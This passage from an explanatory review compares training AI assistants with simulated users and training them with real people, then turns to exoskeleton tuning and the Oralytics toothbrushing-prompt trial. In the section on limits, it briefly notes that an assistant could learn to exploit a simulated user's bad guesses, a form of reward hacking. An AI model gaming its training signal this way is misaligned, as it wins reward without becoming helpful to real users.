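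In the human study, the simplest role-player invented its opening messages while the fine-tuned simulator used real ones, so people's preference could have come from the real openings alone. In the table, real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points separating the two assistants on WildBench. Most of the difference seems to come from the later messages, although people never tested the intermediate versions.

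### Why the role-player taught so little

Suh and colleagues explain this by returning to the idea of the user as the transition function. A role-playing model tends to answer a given reply with much the same clear, cooperative follow-up each time, so the assistant sees only a small part of the range of conversations that people produce. It learns to do well in those conversations, but not necessarily in others. The cooking agent had a similar problem, because it had never met anyone coming the other way round the counter.

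If this is right, the damage should increase as a conversation goes on, because each odd message takes it further from anything the assistant has practised. Suh and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with the second role-player. The gap between the two assistants widened in longer conversations when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-player did.

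The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage over the one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where the user's reactions shape the result. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant.

Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model behind the third role-player with a stronger 32-billion-parameter one raised the assistant's WildBench result from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant's result rose from 60.7% to 61.5% and then 64.8% as the simulator grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that a bigger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a bigger fine-tuned model copies the variety in its human data more accurately.

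### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

A simulator could write believable messages and still represent real users poorly if all its conversations sounded like the same person. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared populations of users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave the goal of each to 24 simulators to generate matching sets of simulated conversations.

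A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers converted these descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P is the share of real conversations in each cluster, Q the share of simulated ones, and M the average of the two, the distance between the populations is

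JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all clusters of P × log(P / M). This quantity, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is 0 when the two populations behave in each way equally often. It rises both when a simulator leaves out something people do and when it does something they rarely do.

On coding tasks, two matched groups of real users were 0.028 apart. The simulators' distance from real users ranged from 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.608 for a small Qwen model, and almost all did worse on writing tasks. Even Gemini failed to reproduce many of the terse users who gave orders and treated the exchange as a transaction. It also produced too many greetings, thanks and expressions of delight.

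Some of this distance may come from a difference in assistants. The real users talked to OpenAI's older models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, and a better assistant would probably change how real people behave too. The comparison between two groups of real users does not control for this, since both groups talked to the older models.

The rankings also differ sharply from those of Zhou and colleagues. HumanLM-opinion came last of 31 on the User-Sim Index but was almost level with the best simulator for coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on the index but came first here. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things, so both rankings could be right, but developers should not expect one number to identify the best simulator for every purpose.

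Mehri and colleagues also found that many simulators behave similarly, especially within a model family. Testing an assistant with five similar simulators may therefore provide little more evidence than testing it with one. Mixing simulators helped when they had different faults. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the distance on coding to 0.226. Some pairs of similar models did no better than the stronger model alone.

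### Training a simulator to be difficult

The newest work tries to build the difficult behaviour into the simulator. *MIMESIS*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, first fine-tunes a model on the user's side of recorded conversations. It then uses a dataset in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply, and trains the simulator to write a private thought of this kind before each message. From the same data, it identifies 13 common habits, such as judging the result by criteria the user never mentions, gradually changing the requirements, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Reinforcement learning then rewards the simulator for showing these habits naturally and at the right moment.

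A simulated user's private thoughts can also help train an assistant. After each exchange, a coaching model reads these thoughts and writes notes on what the assistant should have noticed. Training uses the notes to adjust the assistant's replies, but the finished assistant is given only the public conversation. Live users rarely share such thoughts, although the simulated ones are still a model's guess at what a person would think.

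Across eight test environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held under all nine simulators used for evaluation, none of which was used in training. The same kind of cross-simulator evidence correctly indicated the direction of the effect in Suh and colleagues' work, but it is weaker than a test with people, particularly if the nine simulators share some faults.

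*MIMESIS* also reports that recent commercial models make τ-bench far too easy when they simulate the users, with a GPT-5.5 agent succeeding on 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks. It compares this with a success rate of 63.6% with people. However, Zhou and colleagues measured exactly the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 agent. If the figure comes from their study, part of the apparent gap is due to the newer agent performing better.

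### Learning which questions to ask

A prompted role-player can still teach an assistant something useful if the task is narrow enough. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* applies one to a specific skill, which is finding out what picture a user wants before generating it. The method values a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result without asking

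Suppose a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast and is equally likely to want an oak or a pine table. If the right wood scores 1 and the wrong wood 0, guessing scores 0.5 on average and asking scores 1, so asking adds 0.5. If 90% of users want oak, guessing oak scores 0.9 on average, and asking adds only 0.1. If the user will answer only three questions, the assistant should not use one to ask about the table.

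To create practice material, the researchers split a very detailed image description into separate facts, remove some, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks, and it may run out of patience. The reward is the share of the missing facts that appear in the assistant's final description. Training needed no recordings of people talking to assistants.

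In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 sessions in which they tried to reproduce a reference image. They matched the image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the original model, while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time.

This simulator had a much easier job than the role-player in Suh and colleagues' study, which may explain why it succeeded where the role-player failed. The simulator only had to answer factual questions from a description, and the reward depended on facts that the researchers themselves had removed. Suh and colleagues' role-player had to react to a draft as a dissatisfied person might, and another model had to judge whether the conversation had been helpful. A simulator probably needs to be realistic only in the respects that affect what the assistant is learning. The test with people was similarly narrow, because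 participants had the finished image in front of them, unlike most people who ask for a picture.

### How far the evidence reaches

The people in all three human studies were working on assigned tasks. Someone paid to play an airline customer loses no money if the agent cancels the wrong flight, so they may be calmer than a real customer. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out participants who did not make a reasonable effort to follow instructions, which may have removed some of the most awkward users. For both reasons, the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than the one they measured. Suh and colleagues' participants did choose their own topics, though from a fixed list.

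The fine-tuned simulator imitates people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users have since got used to better assistants and presumably ask for different things. Suh and colleagues therefore built a second simulator from later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Their assistant scored 82.8 with this simulator, compared with 76.8 for the best role-player's assistant, so the advantage did not depend on using conversations from the earlier period.

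The old logs also contain no reactions to the new kinds of reply the assistant produces as it improves, so the simulator has to guess them, and the assistant could learn to exploit its bad guesses. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns from a point in a real conversation, or regularly collecting new conversations with the current assistant and retraining the simulator on them. The second remedy needs live users again, though far fewer than live training would.

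The assistants were also small, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A much larger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users and so have less to gain. It may also be better at exploiting a simulator's weaknesses. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

The most serious doubt is whether the simulator was necessary. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant directly on real WildChat conversations. The assistant wrote the next reply at each point in a conversation and the same judges scored it, but no later turns were simulated. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench checklist items, almost the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with the various simulators, the simulator-trained assistant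 scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. People did not compare the two assistants. Much of the benefit may come from exposure to what real users write, with a smaller part from practising whole conversations.

### The strongest case for simulators

Even with these reservations, the results provide good evidence that an assistant can improve in ways people notice without practising on live people. It did so in writing, where the simulator was trained on old conversations, and in image requests, where the training environment had access to the right answer. In writing, larger simulators were still producing better assistants at 32 billion parameters.

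Simulators also make live testing more efficient. A developer can train several versions of an assistant, discard those that do well only with the simulated user they were trained with, and test the few that remain with people. Suh and colleagues needed only 283 participants to show that one of their assistants had improved and another had not. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for benchmarks, using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks.

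This supports doing most of the training in simulation, but people are still needed for the original conversations, for newer ones as assistants change, and for the final test. The team behind the code editor Cursor argues that training on real users avoids the errors of a simulated user, and the studies here confirm that those errors are large. None of these studies trained the same assistant on live users for comparison, so they cannot show how much better it would have become.

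## Tuning an exoskeleton to its wearer

With wearable robots, unlike chat assistants, researchers have tried both tuning the machine on the people wearing it and training it entirely in simulation. An *exoskeleton* is a powered frame or suit that pushes or pulls on the legs in time with the wearer's steps. In most laboratory versions, motors beside a treadmill move it through cables. Its controller has to choose when in each stride to push, and how hard, to reduce the energy the wearer uses to walk at a given speed, which is called the *metabolic cost* of walking.

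The policy can be as small as two or four numbers that describe the shape of the exoskeleton's push. The wearer is the environment, and the energy saved is the reward. Even with so few numbers to choose, tuning is difficult because each trial requires the wearer to walk for minutes and gives an unreliable result.

### Two minutes of breathing for one measurement

Researchers estimate energy use from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Breathing lags behind the muscles, so a change in effort appears only gradually. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, model the delay with a time constant of 42 seconds:

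measured change after t seconds = true change × (1 − e^(−t/42))

The measurement shows 63% of the true change after 42 seconds, 94% after two minutes and almost 99% after three. In a standard five-minute test, Ding and colleagues therefore use only the last two minutes. During tuning, they cut each trial to two minutes and fit this curve to the breaths to estimate where the measurement would have settled. Earlier work found an average error of about 4% for such estimates, so if two settings differ by 3%, the worse one can easily come out ahead when each is tried only once.

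Trying every combination would take far too long. Four settings with five possible values each give 625 combinations, or almost 21 hours of walking at two minutes per trial.

The wearer also changes during the session. One of the eight participants in Ding and colleagues' study used 32.4% more energy for ordinary walking at the end than at the beginning, and the researchers excluded this person from the energy results. As the wearer tires, a setting looks worse if it is tried later. Practice with the device has the opposite effect.

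### Searching by rank

Zhang, Fiers and colleagues dealt with the noise by relying on rankings in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2017). *Human-in-the-loop optimisation* means adjusting a device while a person uses it, based on measurements of that person. Their ankle exoskeleton had four settings: the peak torque (turning force), when the peak came in the stride, and how long the torque took to rise and to fall. The search worked as follows:

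1. Start with a guess at the best settings and a range of variation around it.
2. Draw a group of candidate settings at random from that range.
3. Have the wearer walk with each candidate for two minutes, and estimate the energy cost.
4. Rank the candidates from lowest to highest cost.
5. Move the guess towards the best candidates, adjust the range, and draw a new group.

The name of this algorithm is *CMA-ES*, and each group of candidates is a *generation*. The new guess is a weighted average,

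new guess = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where x₁ is the best candidate, x₂ the next best, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and favour the best candidates. Since only the order matters, one wildly wrong measurement has a limited effect. The algorithm also widens the range in directions where good candidates lay and narrows it elsewhere.

The search took an hour or more of walking, averaging 83 minutes according to Ding and colleagues. The resulting settings reduced energy use by an average of 24% compared with wearing the device unpowered (Franks, Bryan and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*).

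### Saving trials with a statistical model

Ding and colleagues wanted a shorter search. Their soft suit pulled on the back of the hip with a peak force fixed at 30% of body weight, so the program only had to choose when the pull peaked and when it ended. The program used *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of how the wearer's energy use depends on the settings and uses it to choose the settings for each new trial.

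The model, a *Gaussian process*, assumes that similar settings have similar costs. If p is the time of the peak and e the time when the pull ends, the assumed correlation between the costs of two settings is

correlation = exp(−½ × [(p − p′)² / l₁² + (e − e′)² / l₂²])

where l₁ and l₂ describe how quickly the cost changes with each setting. The program estimates both from the data. Two settings that differ by l₁ in peak time alone have a correlation of 0.61, so a measurement of one provides a good deal of information about the other. For every untried setting, the model gives an expected cost μ and an uncertainty s. The program then picks the setting with the highest *expected improvement* over the lowest cost found so far:

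expected improvement = (best − μ) × Φ(u) + s × φ(u), with u = (best − μ) / s

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. Suppose the lowest energy use so far is 2.30 watts per kilogram of body weight. One option has an expected energy use of 2.28 and an uncertainty of 0.02, which gives an expected improvement of about 0.022. Another has an expected energy use of 2.35 and an uncertainty of 0.15, which gives an expected improvement of 0.038. The program tries the second option because its greater uncertainty gives it a fair chance of turning out much better.

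Each participant walked for a total of 40 minutes, with six preset combinations and then 14 that the program chose. The search settled after 21.4 minutes on average, according to a later analysis. With the chosen settings, participants used 17.4% less energy than when walking in ordinary trousers, and individual savings ranged from 6.7% to 33.9%.

The shorter time is only partly due to the algorithm, because the program had two settings to find instead of four and every participant had worn the suit at least twice before. Most of the best timings lay at the edge of the permitted range, and three participants had the same optimum, at the latest permitted peak and end, so better settings may lie outside the range.

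Ding and colleagues concluded that people need individual settings, but they did not have participants walk with each other's settings. Instead, they calculated from the statistical models that one person's best timing would probably work less well for another. The 17.4% also includes whatever benefit a reasonable standard setting would have provided.

### A wearer who is still learning

Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, separated these effects. Fifteen first-time users walked with powered ankle exoskeletons. Generic settings, averaged from an earlier pilot study, provided a fixed baseline for comparison. After a first day of tests, the participants trained for 72 minutes on each of five further days. One group always trained with the generic settings, another with settings tuned by a CMA-ES search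 that continued from day to day, and a third with a search that restarted each day.

On the first day, the generic settings saved an average of 10% compared with the unpowered device. By the end, in the group with the continuing search, the same generic settings saved 31% and individual settings saved 39%. By these figures, about half of the final saving came from practice and a quarter from individual tuning, and the rest was present on the first day.

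To see how long practice took, the researchers fitted a curve to the cost of walking with the generic settings:

cost after t minutes = a + a₀ × e^(−ωt)

where a is the eventual cost, a₀ the extra cost at the beginning and ω the speed of learning. People came within 5% of the eventual cost after 109 minutes of assisted walking. This is longer than the whole of Ding and colleagues' tuning session, so a program that tunes the device for a beginner is adjusting to someone who will soon walk differently.

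The program's trials also affected how people learned. The group with the continuing search tried widely varied settings at first and less varied ones later. It reached the 5% mark in 131 minutes, compared with 218 for the group that only had the generic settings. These two groups ended up with similar savings from the generic settings. The group whose search restarted each day saved only 17.5% with the generic settings, apparently because it never had long enough with similar settings to learn to use them well. The groups were small, but the differences suggest that exploration can help train the wearer if it narrows over time and can hinder learning otherwise.

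Some settings also took much longer to settle than others. The best timing for the peak torque was clear within two generations, or about 36 minutes. The best strength was still rising after 20 generations, and the fitted curve levelled off at about 32 hours. Many participants disliked the assistance at first and found even the generic torque too strong, but they were comfortable with it by the end. A single session with a beginner will therefore probably settle on a weaker torque than the same person would benefit from later.

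A wearer's improvement during tuning is especially awkward for the Bayesian method, which saves trials by using every measurement, including those from before the improvement. Ding and colleagues note that the method would need some way to forget old data if the person adapts.

Live tuning is much more demanding when the device assists the whole leg. Franks and colleagues tuned 22 settings for the hips, knees and ankles together and reduced energy use by 50% compared with wearing the device without assistance. Only four people took part, all of them co-authors, and each spent at least 50 hours in experiments. The three participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking*, a study of walking with loads, had each already done more than 70 hours of whole-leg tuning. That would be too much to ask of a person recovering from a stroke.

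### A controller trained in simulation

In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) avoided live tuning. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulation of a human body with muscles and a hip exoskeleton, then put it on a real device. The controller adjusted automatically to different activities and reduced wearers' energy use by 24.3% for walking, 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs. Training required no human experiments, but people still had to wear the device to test it.

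Luo and colleagues' walking result is almost the same as Zhang and colleagues', but the two figures have different baselines. According to Popular Science's *AI-enabled virtual training could make robotic exoskeletons more common*, Luo and colleagues compared their result with people walking without the device. Zhang and colleagues compared walking in the device with the power on and off, which gives a larger percentage because wearing an unpowered device takes effort. If someone uses 100 units of energy to walk normally, 115 with the device switched off and 90 with it on, the saving is 10% against normal walking and 22% against the unpowered device.

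| Study | Joints assisted | How the researchers found the settings | Comparison | Energy saved in walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ankle | Live tuning, an hour or more | Device unpowered | 24% |
| Ding and colleagues | Hip | Live tuning, 40 minutes | No device | 17.4% |
| Poggensee and Collins | Ankle | Live tuning over five days | Device unpowered | 39% |
| Franks and colleagues | Hip, knee and ankle | Live tuning over many sessions | Device unpowered | 50% |
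| Luo and colleagues | Hip | Simulation | No device | 24.3% |

The baseline matters most for Franks and colleagues, whose device added 13.5 kg to the wearer's load. The wearers' experience also varied widely, from beginners to researchers with dozens of hours of practice. None of these studies tested both approaches on the same device with the same people, which would be necessary to find out which works better.

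Luo and colleagues nevertheless provide strong evidence that an exoskeleton can help people substantially without any live tuning. Tuning the controller to each wearer afterwards could still add to the benefit. In Poggensee and Collins's study, individual settings saved about nine percentage points more than generic ones even after long practice, though that study used a different joint and kind of controller.

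### Simulating people who cannot do the trials

The strongest reason to use simulation is that people with impaired walking, who may need an exoskeleton most, often cannot walk for hours to tune it. When Luo and colleagues published their paper, they were still in the early stages of testing their method with older adults and people with neurological conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*.

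Leem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-plore*, tried to simulate such people and how they adapt. Their virtual body has 23 bones and 164 muscles and wears a hip exoskeleton with two settings:

torque at time t = κ × [sin(right hip angle) − sin(left hip angle)], measured Δt seconds earlier

The gain κ sets the strength of the assistance, and Δt sets its delay. A neural network learns to make the body walk at a given speed and step length while using little energy. Leem and colleagues adjusted the formula for muscle energy until the body's most energy-efficient walking speed matched the speed people prefer.

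This still left open how a person would respond to being pushed. The researchers assumed that people mainly avoid having the device work against them, and added a term to the reward:

interaction reward = 1 + (1/κ) × (sum over both legs of the device's power, counted only when negative)

The power is negative when the device resists the leg's movement. Leem and colleagues tested this assumption against published measurements of people walking at 4 km/h. When the delay increased from 0.05 to 0.25 seconds, the power received from the device rose by a factor of 1.88 in people and 1.73 in the simulation. Without the extra term, the simulated power fell to 0.67 of its starting value. It barely changed when the researchers instead rewarded the simulated body for getting as much assistance as possible. This fits with Poggensee and Collins's finding that people took less mechanical power from the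 device as they became expert, even though they saved more energy.

Leem and colleagues then ran many simulations, trained a second network to predict energy use for any settings, and searched that network for the settings with the lowest energy use. Bayesian optimisation had no advantage here, because simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers. The researchers also weakened or shortened particular muscles in the simulations to produce five types of impaired walking. In four of them, the best strength of assistance changed almost linearly with the severity of the impairment. Crouched walking is stable but tiring, and the assistance reduced the effort. Toe-walking is less stable, and the researchers suggest that a strong push could make it even less so, which is why it needs only a little assistance. The search gave no consistent answer for foot drop, in which the toes kept hitting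 the ground.

No one has yet tested these settings on people. The human data used for comparison came from experiments others had published, and Leem and colleagues designed the simulation to match some of the same trends, so the agreement is not an independent test. The results for impaired walking are predictions about virtual patients. The researchers' claim that the method can serve as an alternative to experimental trials is premature, because they also write that trials with people, including patients, are still necessary.

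Leem and colleagues criticise Luo and colleagues' simulation for relying on imitated movements and failing to match natural walking. But Luo and colleagues' controller has helped real people, and the settings from *Exo-plore* have not yet done so. An unrealistic simulation can still be useful, as with the artificial cooking partners.

### Why legs are easier to simulate than conversations

Simulation can work here partly because a simulated walker, unlike a simulated chat user, follows known mechanics, and engineers have reasonable models of how muscles produce force. Researchers can also measure the objective, energy use, in a person and estimate it in a simulation.

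People also tend to walk in ways that save energy, which is largely the goal the device is tuned for. A simulated wearer that adapts by minimising energy will therefore behave roughly like a real one. Developers have no such simple objective for a simulated chat user.

The main weakness of simulation is that mechanics alone does not determine how a person adapts. *Coupled exoskeleton assistance simplifies control and maintains metabolic benefits* avoided this problem by having the simulated joints follow normal walking, but real wearers change their gait. *Springs vs. motors* notes that simulations of exoskeletons have not always agreed with experiments.

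The two approaches can also be combined. Ding and colleagues suggest first estimating energy use with a simulated body, so that live tuning needs fewer trials. *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms* (Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi, Pipinos and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on data from ten healthy adults and used it to search for good settings. For patients, a simulated starting point followed by a short live adjustment seems the most promising option, because it minimizes walking and still checks the settings on the wearer.

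### What energy cost leaves out

A setting that saves energy can still be unpleasant. In Franks and colleagues' study, the search often pushed the ankle torque as high and as late in the stride as the limits allowed. When the researchers later assisted several joints at once, participants found these torques too strong to walk in comfortably, so the researchers lowered the maximum by a fifth. The search measured only energy, so comfort depended on limits set by hand. These limits kept exploration tolerable but may have excluded settings that would save more energy.

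Measuring energy use can also miss physical strain. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (Poggensee and Collins, 2024) found that strong ankle assistance made muscles around the unassisted joints work harder, even though the whole body used less energy. Poggensee and Collins recommend studying this over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries. A two-minute breath measurement would not show such an injury developing, and a test on a constant-speed treadmill reveals little about whether the wearer could recover from a stumble on an uneven pavement.

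Asking wearers what they prefer would capture some of what the breath measurement misses, and some researchers have tuned exoskeletons this way. But Franks and colleagues cite evidence that people notice a change in energy use only when it reaches about 20%, so they may not feel smaller reductions that would matter over a long day. Preferences also change with practice. Beginners in Poggensee and Collins's first study would probably have chosen a weaker push than the one they were comfortable with after five days of training.

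## Reinforcement learning in a toothbrushing trial

Oralytics is a phone app, paired with an electric toothbrush, for people at risk of dental disease. An hour before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, a reinforcement learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a chance to win a gift. The algorithm therefore has only two chances a day to learn from each person, whereas an exoskeleton wearer can try several settings in an afternoon. The algorithm's designers prepared it in simulation, but it kept learning from participants during a registered clinical trial.

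*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each person took part for 70 days, which gave 140 decisions per person and 11,060 in total. An engineering fault spoiled the records of seven participants, leaving 10,080 decisions for analysis.

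These numbers are tiny compared with those in simulated training. The cooking-game agents practised for millions of time steps, and the Oralytics team simulated about 94 million decisions just to compare eight versions of its algorithm. The real trial produced about one ten-thousandth as many decisions in ten months.

### What the algorithm observes and what it is rewarded for

The algorithm's state consists of the time of day (morning or evening), how well the person brushed over the past week, how often they received prompts that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The brushing and prompt measures are weekly averages that give more weight to recent sessions, so the latest session counts about 2.6 times as much as the one a week earlier.

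Brushing quality, Q, is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm could learn to maximise Q directly, but it might then send too many prompts and people would start to ignore them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore subtract a cost whenever the algorithm sends a prompt:

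reward = Q − cost of the prompt

In the trial, sending a prompt reduced the reward by 80 if the person had recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and had received prompts more than half the time. It reduced the reward by a further 40 for anyone who had received prompts more than 80% of the time. If neither condition held, there was no reduction. Suppose someone averages 120 seconds and has recently received prompts 60% of the time. If they brush for 120 seconds after another prompt, the reward is 40, but the same brushing without a prompt earns 120. A prompt is worth sending to this person only if it adds more than 80 seconds of brushing.

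### A simple model shared by everyone

The algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, which learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state but does not learn how the action changes later states. A fuller method would also estimate how today's prompt affects brushing on later days. Trella and colleagues thought that 140 noisy decisions per person were too few to estimate these effects. A bandit also updates quickly and reliably, which is an advantage in a trial because nobody can redesign the algorithm halfway through. The cost term is a rough substitute for the delayed effects that the bandit cannot learn.

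The model itself is a linear regression. It predicts the benefit of sending a prompt as

benefit = β₁ × evening + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × opened app yesterday + β₅

and estimates the five β values from the data. Similar terms predict the reward the person would earn anyway. A linear model can't represent, say, a prompt that works only for moderately good brushers, but it has few quantities to estimate and dental experts can read it. The designers also arranged the regression so that mistakes in predicting ordinary brushing would not distort the estimated benefit of a prompt.

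Every participant shares the same β values. This is called *full pooling*, and the noise in the data explains its appeal. In the pilot study, brushing quality typically differed from the model's prediction by about 62 seconds. If half of n decisions are prompts, the standard error of the estimated average benefit is roughly

2 × 62 / √n

With one person's 140 decisions, this gives a margin of error of about 21 seconds either way at 95% confidence. With all 10,080 usable decisions it shrinks to about 2.4 seconds. A useful prompt might add only a few seconds on average, so an algorithm that learned from one person alone would probably still be guessing when that person's 70 days ended. (The exoskeleton programs could tune each wearer separately because a good setting made a much larger difference relative to the noise.)

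Pooling assumes that two people in the same state respond alike. If evening prompts help one and irritate the other, the shared model learns an average effect that is wrong for both. The algorithm can still treat people differently when their recent brushing or app use differs, but it cannot learn that one person responds differently from others in the same state.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked the choice to pool data across participants by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulator fitted to the participants' data. Brushing quality averaged 69.7 seconds per session with full pooling and 69.4 seconds with separate learning for each person. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference is statistically clear, but it is only about 0.3 seconds, and there was practically no difference for the worst-brushing quarter of participants, so this result gives little reason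 to require pooling.

### Keeping the choice random

The algorithm starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each β, and updates it to a *posterior* as data arrive. *Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is a standard way to choose actions with such a model. The algorithm draws one set of β values at random from the posterior and sends a prompt if those values predict a benefit. It therefore sends a prompt most of the time when the prompt will probably help, and about half the time when the effect is uncertain, which is how it explores.

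Oralytics modifies this rule. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, convert each predicted benefit x, in seconds, into a probability of sending the prompt,

probability = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5 × e^(−0.515x))

and average it over the posterior. (Their paper gives the constant before the exponential as 3 in one place and 5 in another, but only 5 produces the 30% that they state for a benefit of zero.) Suppose that the expected benefit is 5 seconds with an uncertainty of 10. Ordinary posterior sampling would send the prompt 69% of the time, and Oralytics sends it about 54% of the time. Even if the model becomes completely sure that a prompt helps, the probability never exceeds 80%, and it never falls below 20% for a useless one.

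Under these limits, somebody who would benefit from every prompt misses about 28 of the 140, and somebody who benefits from none still receives about 28. But the limits also let researchers keep observing what happens with and without a prompt in every kind of situation, a comparison that the logs of commercial translation services lack. They also allow the algorithm to recover from a mistaken early conclusion, because it keeps collecting evidence that could contradict that conclusion.

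When many people share one model, a small chance difference in the early data can change everyone's prompts, so the same trial run twice might produce quite different treatment. The gradual curve makes the probabilities more stable from one run to the next. A curve ten times as steep did slightly better in simulation, but the team chose the gentler one because it would give later analyses more statistical power.

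Two decisions about timing also favoured caution over speed. The model updated only once a week, early on Sunday morning, because daily updates barely improved the simulated results and would have complicated the statistics. The algorithm acted on its prior alone until the first update after the fifteenth participant had started, a period the team expected to last about five weeks.

That prior came from a pilot in which nine people used the app for 35 days. With recent brushing and prompting at the midpoint of their scales, the pilot estimates implied that a morning prompt reduced brushing by about 57 seconds for people who had not opened the app the day before, and by about 5 seconds for those who had. The team considered it scientifically implausible that a prompt would make someone brush less straight afterwards, so they replaced the 57-second loss with zero but kept the 53-second advantage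 of having opened the app. The algorithm therefore began the trial expecting a prompt in that situation to add 53 seconds for a recent app user, rather than subtract about 5.

The estimates were extremely noisy because they came from nine people, and the designers made the prior uncertain enough for real data to correct it. The adjustment still made the prior more favourable to prompts than the evidence it was based on.

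### A simulator with no prompts in its data

The team had to choose between versions of the algorithm before any large group had used it. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), a set of guidelines that uses Oralytics as an example, reports that the data available at that stage came from an earlier study, ROBAS 2, which tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. ROBAS 2 recorded how long people brushed but not how hard they pressed, so the team later rebuilt its simulator from ROBAS 3, which followed 31 people for 90 days with better sensors.

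For each person, the designers fitted a two-part model. One part gives the probability that the person brushes in a given session, and the other gives the length and quality of the brushing if they do. To simulate a trial, the program draws 70 of these artificial people at random, with repeats, adds five of them to the trial every two weeks, and lets the algorithm send them prompts.

But nobody in either study had received a prompt, so the designers had to make assumptions about how people would react to one. They assumed that a prompt never reduces brushing in the session it precedes, that its effect is a quarter or an eighth the size of ordinary influences such as the time of day, and that it varies from person to person. They also assumed three different rates at which people tire of prompts. Combined with two versions of how brushing changes over time, these assumptions gave 12 simulated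 environments. The team tested eight versions of the algorithm in each environment, with 100 simulated trials per combination.

Researchers can use a simulator like this to answer questions whose answer is the same in all 12 worlds. Full pooling had a higher average than separate learning in every world, by about 0.2 to 1.3 seconds per session. Trella and colleagues say that it also did better for the worst-brushing quarter in every world, but their results contain a few exceptions, which are small enough to be chance. The simulator is also useful for testing whether the software can handle staggered recruitment and people who rarely open the app.

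The simulator cannot show whether prompts work, because the designers built their effect into it. The same problem affects the cost term: the faster the simulated people tire of prompts, the heavier the penalty for frequent prompts that does best in simulation. The team originally set both penalties to 100. In the pilot, people who had received more prompts tended to brush for longer, which suggested that no penalty was necessary. The designers distrusted such a small study but no longer fully trusted their first guess, so they settled on 80 and 40, which still did well in simulation. This is a sensible compromise between two weak sources of evidence, but the values don't measure how people feel about prompts.

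### Fixed rules for a changing policy

US rules for publicly funded clinical trials require researchers to register the treatment in advance, so that others can see exactly what they tested. Because the algorithm's policy changed every week, Trella and colleagues fixed the *procedure* for changing it beforehand, including the model, the prior, the reward and the update times. Staff could repair faults, but they tried to avoid improvised changes to the algorithm itself.

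The fixed limits also make it safe to keep updating the policy every week. Whatever the Oralytics algorithm learns, it can only choose whether to send a prompt that people wrote beforehand, at most twice a day, with a sending probability between 20% and 80%. This argument depends on the app having so few ways to act, so it would not carry over to an agent that writes its own messages.

Most of the practical risk came from the software around the algorithm. The toothbrush sent data through an outside company to a central program, which passed the data to the algorithm and sent the algorithm's decisions to the phone. The phone could collect new decisions only when the participant opened the app, which many people would not do every day, so each morning the algorithm drew up a schedule for all the remaining days of the 70-day period. It used current information for that day, an approximation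 of the participant's state for the next two weeks, and a coin flip after that. Someone who never opened the app again would still receive prompts, but they would become less personalized over time.

The schedule was also one of three *fallbacks*, procedures that the team specified in advance for when something broke. The trial used all three.

| Fault | Occasions | Participants affected | Fallback |
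|---|---|---|---|
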